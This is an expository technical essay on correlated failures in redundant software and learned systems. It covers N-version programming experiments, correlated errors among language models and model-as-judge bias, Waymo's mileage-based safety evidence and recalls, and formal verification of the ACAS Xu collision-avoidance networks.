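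In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The programmers had already tested their programs, and the 200 cases served only to screen out unsuitable ones. The later UCLA study, with six versions, had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. In the 1986 programs, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code often caused failures on the same input, which a count of identical faults would miss.

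A NASA-led replication answers the critics better than any of these arguments. Four universities produced twenty programs with a method close to UCLA's own, and a group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, analysed their failures and also rejected independence. All these experiments used students and small programs, so they do not show how often professional teams' programs fail together. However, Knight and Leveson found that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. They limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and said that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, though such systems could still be useful.

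### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. They imagine all the versions that programmers might write to a specification. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the share of those versions that fail on it. Two versions chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that the system meets in use, the probability that both fail is

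E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose 7% of versions fail on each of the most difficult 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.07, or 0.0007, which is about the average that Knight and Leveson observed. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together with probability 0.0007², or 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.07², or 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times as high. The two versions do fail independently on any given input. But a failure of the first is a sign that the input is difficult, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.0007 to 0.07.

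Better programmers would not change this ratio. If only 0.7% of versions failed on the same 1% of inputs, individual and coincident failures would both be rarer, but coincident failures would still be 100 times as common as they would be if versions failed independently. In the 1986 data, an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs per million, compared with about 0.4 per million if their failures had been independent.

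The variance also raises the number of versions needed. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, an average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but takes seventeen under their model. Adding versions makes the vote worse on any input where more than half of all versions fail. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a vote of three will fail on it about 65% of the time, and a vote of very many will fail almost always.

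### Deliberately different methods

The model assumes that all the teams draw on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens if a manager makes teams use different methods, for example different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that a version from method A and one from method B both fail is

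E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. So programs written by deliberately different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which programs written separately by a single method cannot do on average.

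The methods have to differ a great deal, however. In the example above, suppose method B also fails 7% of the time on 1% of inputs. If none of its difficult inputs are also difficult for A, the two versions never fail together. If a tenth of them are, coincident failures are still ten times as common as under independence. The overlap has to fall to one hundredth before coincident failures are only as common as independence predicts.

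Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the covariance was positive in the Knight and Leveson data and negative in another experiment, which they call rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real project. A manager who chooses a second method only because it is different may get a worse program and lose more reliability than the diversity adds.

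Aircraft makers have drawn different conclusions. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, although certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

### When language models write the versions

N-version programming has remained rare because writing a program several times is expensive. Large language models, learned systems that generate text and code, have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used five coding agents (programs that let a language model write, run and correct code), 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48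 passed the 200 acceptance cases and were then tested on a million random inputs.

| Per million inputs | Knight and Leveson, 27 student programs | Ron and colleagues, 48 AI programs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Failures of an average single version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of an average vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
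| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The last row follows from the versions' separate failure rates. Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 18 for the students' programs but only 3 for the AI programs, even though the AI programs had fewer coincident failures.

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must have failed on about 416 inputs each on average, slightly more than the average single version. Voting therefore tended either to remove every failure or to give no improvement, as one would expect if many versions shared the same fault. An engineer choosing three of these programs could not have told which kind of group they formed, since all had passed the acceptance test. Using different languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counts 426 coincident failures among the Pascal programs alone,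 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs, so almost the same inputs caused several versions to fail in every language.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to places where the specification is weak. Knight and Leveson, who had revised the same specification after an earlier experiment, thought that none of the faults shared by programs in their experiment came from an ambiguity in the specification. On either view, some parts of the task were harder than others for everybody, and Eckhardt and Lee's model requires only that.

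A broader test gives a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and counted a program as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. The share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the versions. Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages or changing the instructions. The baseline treats all tests as equally difficult, so some of the shortfall comes from differences in test difficulty rather than similarities between the models, but it limits the benefit of voting either way.

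### The same wrong answer

Shared failures also occur outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

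Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design, but it was also high between models with no known connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. They note that Goel and others, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but other models will be less likely to catch those that remain.

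Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who misread a question would also tend to choose the same wrong option. A few questions may have a wrong official answer, and then the most accurate models would agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. So the figures do not show how much of the agreement comes from similar training.

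### Using one model to check another

Developers often let one model grade another's work because it is cheaper than employing people. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treating its answers as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked errors they had in common as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked some of those models' correct answers as wrong.

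Engineers considered a similar shortcut in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson describe proposals to run two versions of a program on very many test cases and accept every output on which the two versions agreed. Two earlier experiments had used this method to check their programs, so they could have missed any error that both versions made.

Suppose that one model answers four-option questions, a second model checks it by answering the same questions, and an answer passes if both choose it. Each model gets 20% of the questions wrong. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely, both choose the same wrong answer on 1.3% of questions, and 2% of the answers that pass are wrong. Suppose instead that the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they choose the same answer 60% of the time, as on the Stanford leaderboard.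 Both then choose the same wrong answer on 6% of questions, and about 8% of the answers that pass are wrong. The check still removes more than half of the errors, but anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining error rate by a factor of four.

Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though disagreement is a useful warning. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge-model pair against known correct answers. This measures joint errors directly, as Butler and Finelli said engineers must. At an error rate of 8%, a few hundred questions are enough for a useful estimate.

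## Judging self-driving cars by miles driven

Self-driving cars use learned systems to recognise what is around them, so engineers cannot predict their behaviour by reading the code. The most obvious test is to drive them in traffic and count the failures. However, fatal crashes are much rarer than wrong answers from a language model. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher.

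### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock apply the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to miles. Let R be the probability that a car drives one mile without causing a death, which is 1 − 0.0000000109 at the human rate. After n independent miles without a death, the confidence C that the car is no worse than human drivers is

C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 0.95, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

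This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, takes (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years, and a safer fleet would need longer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the death rate is acceptable before developers sell the cars.

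The calculation gives every mile the same chance of a death, although an icy road at night is more dangerous than a sunny suburb. An average rate still works if the test has the same mix of driving conditions as real use. The calculation also assumes that miles are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet. Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but all the cars run the same software, so one snowstorm could expose the same fault in hundreds of them. The software must also stay the same throughout the test.

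### What 271 million miles have shown

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock required. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the national rate for human drivers, about three people would die over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would give only about 95% confidence. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It compares more common events instead, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

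| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 95% reduction in the top row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three, where the human benchmark predicts about 58. If such crashes occur at random and independently, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could lie between 85% and 99%. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the lower end would still be 70%.

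Waymo's researchers have described their method in peer-reviewed papers, including one from 2025 that covers 56.7 million miles. That paper found 85% fewer serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The figures for nearly five times that distance are similar. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. Its cars were in 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against 169 expected. At intersections, they were in 15 crashes with injuries, against 404 expected.

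The human benchmark is harder to establish than Waymo's own crash rate. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark varies widely by area, with 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are closer, at 0.67 and 0.56, so the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 71% reduction in Phoenix comes mainly from the benchmark. Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to account for the roughly 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

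The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars.

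There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary city streets. The evidence does not cover freeways or snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The data also combine all of Waymo's software releases. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for reliable comparisons, but a fault may exist in only one release.

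### The school buses

In the United States, drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, so that children can cross. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

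Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The feature itself had not changed, but it now received different predictions. In some encounters the software classified the car as blocking a school bus and moved it out of the way by driving past the bus.

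Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. It installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. The police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone. The Austin school district had videos of 20 illegal passes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. In the statement announcing the recall, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

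That figure was compatible with the fault, because passing a stopped bus injures somebody only if a child steps out at that moment. Suppose that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in 100 of them, and finds a child in its path on one in 100 of those passes. It would then endanger a child once every 100 million miles, close to the rate at which human drivers kill people. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the fleet covered roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks or so before the correction. On the assumed numbers, it would illegally pass about 16 buses in that time and most likely find no child in its path. Even without a death, 16 million miles would leave an upper bound of 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate.

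The problem continued after the software was corrected. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five human drivers. The software had done what the corrected version was supposed to do, and the failure came from the remote assistance, another part of the system.

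In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had occurred after Waymo installed the correction (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

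### Vehicle, subsystem and model

Engineers can reduce the miles they need by testing parts of the car separately. In *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae of the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO divide the task into three levels: the whole driving system in the vehicle; its subsystems for perception, planning and control; and the learned models these may contain, such as a neural network that labels objects in camera images. Only the whole system interacts with the physical world, so engineers have to derive the requirements for each model from what the vehicle will encounter.

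A shaft can be specified by a diameter with upper and lower limits, but nobody can describe a pedestrian that exactly, so Kuwajima and colleagues at DENSO propose using the test data as the specification. Developers usually split one collection of images at random into training data and test data. The two sets therefore resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles what the car will meet on the road. Kuwajima and colleagues would instead decide which conditions the car will meet and how often, and then collect test images in those proportions.

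*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) gives an example that divides driving by weather and time of day and sets a target for each condition, such as labelling 90% of pedestrians correctly in daytime and 85% at night. To show what can go wrong, the table adds the assumptions that the service runs mostly on wet winter evenings and that the model finds only half of the pedestrians on rainy nights.

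| Condition | Share of driving, DENSO example | Share of driving, winter evenings (assumed) | Pedestrians detected, DENSO target | Pedestrians detected, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Fine night | 30% | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 50% | 85% | 50% (assumed) |

If pedestrians appear in the same proportions as the driving, the overall detection rate is the sum of each condition's share times its detection rate. For the weaker model in the DENSO mix, it is

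0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 84.5%

A model that met all the targets would reach 88%, so a single overall figure barely shows the weakness. In the winter mix, the weaker model detects only 68.5% of pedestrians. It misses twice as many as before, although its accuracy in each condition is unchanged. The model that meets the targets falls only from 88% to 86%, because it performs about equally well in every condition. Distribution shift therefore reduces detection most when a model is weak in a condition that was rare in the tests.

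To fix this by reporting each condition separately, engineers would need far more than four conditions. A wet road at night may also have glare, roadworks or a pedestrian in dark clothes. Twenty such features, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations, and no test set can cover them all. Engineers can instead cover every pair of features, which gives only 760 combinations, but they may then miss a failure that occurs only when three features are present together. The DENSO researchers mention a catalogue of 1,469 known risks for computer vision, which can serve as a checklist but cannot include risks that nobody has thought of.

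### Change anything, change everything

Replacing a bearing does not alter the gear beside it. Kuwajima and colleagues warn that learned models lack this separation between parts, and call the problem "Change Anything Change Everything". Training adjusts all of a model's parameters together to reduce its total error. If developers add pictures of rainy nights to the training data, training may change parameters that the model also uses on fine days. An earlier test result for fine days then applies only to the old model, so the developers have to repeat the test.

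A very small learned system shows how this happens. Suppose a car estimates the distance to a pedestrian by combining a camera and a radar, and each is typically wrong by one metre, independently of the other. Training that minimises the average squared error gives each sensor a weight of 0.5. The manufacturer then fits a better camera with a typical error of half a metre. Retraining gives weights in inverse proportion to the squared errors, so the camera's weight rises to 0.8 and the radar's falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the radar itself hasn't changed.

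On ordinary days, the new system has a typical error of 0.45 metres, compared with 0.71 for the old one. Suppose that in fog either camera misjudges the distance by 10 metres while the radar is right. The old system would then be wrong by 5 metres and the new one by 8. The better camera makes the system less accurate in a condition that was too rare to influence the training, and testing the camera and radar separately would not have revealed this.

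The school-bus fault was similar, although Waymo did not state in its filing whether the changed prediction method involved retraining. Ordinary software can also fail this way when one part relies on unspecified behaviors of another. A learned model makes such failures more likely because every retraining can change those behaviors, and engineers have no list of them to check.

Kuwajima and colleagues suggest surrounding the model with ordinary rules so that developers can meet new requirements without retraining it. Waymo's correction had the same effect as such a rule, since the software no longer prioritises getting out of a bus's way over waiting for the stop arm. However, such a rule helps only if the car recognises the bus and its signals, which still depends on perception. Kuwajima and colleagues also recommend redundant and diverse designs to compensate for a model's errors, but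 these reduce risk only to the extent that the designs fail on different inputs.

### Does machine learning break the V-model?

The V-model requires precise specifications at each level, often because different companies supply the parts. In her keynote *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) reports the safety researcher Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks this model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Shaw agrees that a statistical basis cannot support the hard assurances safety engineering needs, and makes the point about large language models in particular.

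Reliability figures for gearboxes are probabilities too, so probability alone cannot be the problem. A gearbox designer can combine these figures because each part has a fairly stable failure rate under stated conditions, and the designer knows something about how failures depend on one another. A detection rate is much less stable, as the winter evenings showed, and a model's errors often occur together. Suppose a model misses 12% of pedestrians in single images, and the car takes ten images before it has to brake. If the misses were independent, the model would miss a pedestrian in all ten images less than once in a billion times. If the cause is a dark coat, which is the same in every image, the figure could be close to 12%. Koopman's conclusion therefore holds for a V-model in which engineers verify a learned part once and then treat it like a bearing, but it is less convincing if they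 state the conditions and measure how the part's errors depend on one another.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) attempt the second kind. They start from a safety target for the whole system, use fault trees to find which combinations of failures would violate it, and set a permitted probability of error for each learned component. To estimate a classifier's actual probability of error, they combine the operational profile with evidence about how often small changes to an input alter the answer. They thus measure continuity instead of assuming it. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The result is only as good as the operational profile, which is hard to know for images of a street, so they also propose to keep estimating the method's key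 quantities while the system is in service.

Shaw also wants to keep assurance. She argues that complete specifications were always rare, even for ordinary software. In their place, she would record each important property's value, how confident we are in it and where it came from, so that readers can tell a measured response time from an expert's guess. For a pedestrian detector, such a record could show that the 88% figure was measured in one mix of weather and is uncertain in any other.

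### Scenarios, limits and monitoring

Scenario testing creates rare events instead of waiting for them. Kuwajima and colleagues describe PEGASUS, a German project in which carmakers, suppliers and researchers developed such tests. Its engineers first describe a scenario in words, for example a child running out from behind a parked van. They then define its parameters, such as the car's speed and the distance to the child, and give each a distribution. Finally they draw values from these distributions, run them in a simulator, and repeat the critical cases on a test track. If a child runs out like this once in 100,000 miles, 10,000 simulated runs test the car against this danger as often as a billion miles of driving would.

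Simulated reconstructions of real crashes are the best available evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests depend on the accuracy of the simulator, and human crashes cannot include mistakes that only software makes. Engineers can easily add a school bus to the test scenarios, but the 2025 school bus fault appeared only when the software also calculated that the car was in the bus's way.

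Engineers can also limit where and when a car drives. The permitted conditions are called its operational design domain. If the weaker model in the table never drove on rainy nights, its overall detection rate would be 88% in the DENSO mix and 87% in the winter mix, so the shift would hardly matter. Waymo used this approach in spring 2026 after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes. The company tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for 3,791 vehicles while its engineers worked on a permanent remedy, according to the recall summary *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). Such limits protect people only if the operator notices in time that conditions have changed, for instance when a storm begins during a trip.

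Monitoring in service can reveal conditions that nobody listed. The DENSO researchers cite a technique that records which patterns of activity occur inside a neural network on its training data and raises an alarm when a new input produces a different pattern. Monitoring the fleet let Waymo detect the school-bus fault soon after the release and correct it in every car within about two months. But passengers and schoolchildren were exposed to the fault in the meantime, and the corrected software was a new program with no driving record of its own.

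In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, concerning closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so nobody could have inferred from its good results how the cars would behave at a closed freeway lane.

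## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, verified one at a time

The networks in a self-driving car are so large that engineers mostly have to sample their behaviour. For a small enough network, they can prove how it responds to every input in a region, including untested ones. Researchers have done this most often with an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

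The designers of ACAS Xu first calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. A prototype replaces the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees a second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical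 separation (rounded to one of nine values). The system runs the network that matches the current combination.

### Proving a property for a whole region of inputs

An ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes in six layers. Each node multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is therefore linear on each side of zero. If an engineer fixes which side of zero each node's sum falls on, the whole network becomes a linear function, and a standard algorithm called simplex can decide whether any input in a region produces a forbidden output.

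Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so examining the nodes separately shows only that y is at most 2. To prove the limit of 1.5, the engineer searches each combination of pieces for a counterexample.

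| First node | Second node | Inputs in this case | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes x on | Zero | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Zero | Passes −x on | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Passes x on | Passes −x on | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | Zero | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |

No case contains an output above 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

Every additional node doubles the number of cases, so 300 nodes give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice:

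1. It treats each node's sum and the node's value after the ReLU as two separate variables, and looks for numbers that satisfy all the weighted sums and would violate the property. At this stage it ignores the ReLUs.
2. It finds a node whose two variables do not match, corrects one of them, and repairs any sums that the correction has upset.
3. If it has to correct the same node five times, it splits the problem in two, one for each piece of that ReLU.
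4. Throughout, it calculates tighter limits on the variables. If a node's sum cannot be negative anywhere in the region, the node needs no split.
5. It stops when everything matches, which gives a real counterexample, or when every branch has ended in a contradiction, which proves the property.

Suppose x in the small network can lie between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether y can reach 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises y to 0.5. It then raises the first node's value to 0.5, so that the two nodes' values add up to y, and does the same to that node's sum and then to x. The second node's sum is now −0.5, which its ReLU turns into zero, which matches the node's current value. Reluplex has found the answer, x = 0.5, without splitting any nodes. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others.

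### True statements about single networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all of them. Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. The researchers considered 35 of the counterexamples acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The other showed that a network differed from the original table, which the designers planned to correct by retraining. Because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, Katz and colleagues do not claim its proofs are completely certain.

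Later programs are much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for the same ten properties on a slightly larger set of 186 combinations. Three programs settled all of them, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved the property for 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47.

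One of the properties Reluplex proved is that none of the 42 networks it checked outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The proof covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet a second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At these speeds they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so if both are at the same altitude, the advisory comes far too late. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice would actually prevent collisions.

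### What happened when the networks steered

In flight, each advisory turns the aircraft, which changes the distance and bearing that the system receives a second later. Engineers call this a closed loop, because a component's outputs affect its next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the prototype prevents collisions in this loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns exactly as advised, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They counted a flight as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

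They worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed and heading. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether they would issue the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this step until no earlier position was possible or the intruder was out of the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles). To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded the networks' inputs. They then replayed the resulting collisions on the original system without rounding, and usually found a real one within a minute. The table gives four of them.

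| Aircraft's speed, feet per second | Intruder's speed, feet per second | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder was in range. The aircraft ended up flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which caught up with it. |
| 114 | 1,100 | The intruder approached from behind on a path that the aircraft was already leaving. The system turned the aircraft back into that path. |
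| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft were due to lose their vertical separation in 75 seconds. The system kept ordering a right turn until they met. |
| 111 | 390 | The advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn about 17 seconds before the collision. |

Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented the collision at 140 feet per second. But the aircraft flew about a mile and a half after its first turn advisory, so a different turn might also have prevented it.

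They find the collision at 114 feet per second particularly worrying, because the system caused it. Given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. With the system's advice, they came within 254 feet.

The way the system encodes the bearing probably caused the collision at 111 feet per second. The system represents the bearing as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so the number jumps from one end of the range to the other when an intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft. The aircraft move continuously, and a ReLU network's scores change continuously with its inputs, so the discontinuity comes from converting the position into a number.

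### Why the proofs did not add up to safe flight

The collisions do not contradict anything Reluplex proved. None of the ten properties applies at any moment of the flight in which the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. At equal altitude, each one requires a much faster aircraft, a slower intruder, or an intruder flying in almost exactly the opposite direction.

More properties of the same kind would not have been enough. Each property relates one set of inputs to one advisory, but this flight involved about sixty advisories in a row. Whether a turn is safe depends on how the aircraft then moves and which advisories follow, which the properties don't describe. The choice of network also depends on the previous advisory, so the 45 networks affect one another even though researchers verified them separately. The decomposition failed because the networks' specifications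 together did not imply the system's specification.

Random simulation would have missed some of the collisions. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters, the number in an earlier evaluation of the networks, and repeated this a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In those simulations, no aircraft faster than 343 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

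Bak and Tran proved safety in one restricted case. Under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs never leads to a collision if the aircraft always flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof took 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, but designers could build the rounding into the aircraft's system. The network would then behave like a large lookup table, and the proof would apply to the system that flies, as long as the other assumptions held.

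### Contracts between components

Assume-guarantee reasoning addresses the gap between component proofs and system safety by checking that each component's neighbours and surroundings establish the assumptions in its contract. Suppose that a distance sensor has assumption A₁ and guarantee G₁, and a brake controller that uses its readings has assumption A₂ and guarantee G₂. Let E be what engineers know about the surroundings, including how the car moves, and S the safety requirement for the car. Once they have verified each component against its own contract, they still have to show that

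E implies A₁

E and G₁ together imply A₂

E, G₁ and G₂ together imply S

For example, A₁ could be that the air is clear, G₁ that the measured distance is within 2 metres of the true distance, and A₂ that the controller receives distances accurate to within 2 metres. G₂ could be that the car brakes fully whenever the true gap is below 40 metres, and S that it stops before hitting the car ahead. Suppose instead that the sensor is accurate only to within 3 metres, and its contract guarantees only that. Both components still fulfil their contracts, but the second line fails, so the proof of S fails too.

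In a closed loop, braking also affects what the sensor measures next, so each contract may depend on the other. To avoid circular reasoning, engineers show that the assumptions hold at the start, and that if the assumptions and guarantees hold at one time step, the assumptions hold at the next. For ACAS Xu, they would need a set of situations that includes every possible start, includes no collisions, and has no advisory leading out of it. Bak and Tran's counterexamples show that no such set exists for the prototype.

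### Why "detects pedestrians" is a poor contract

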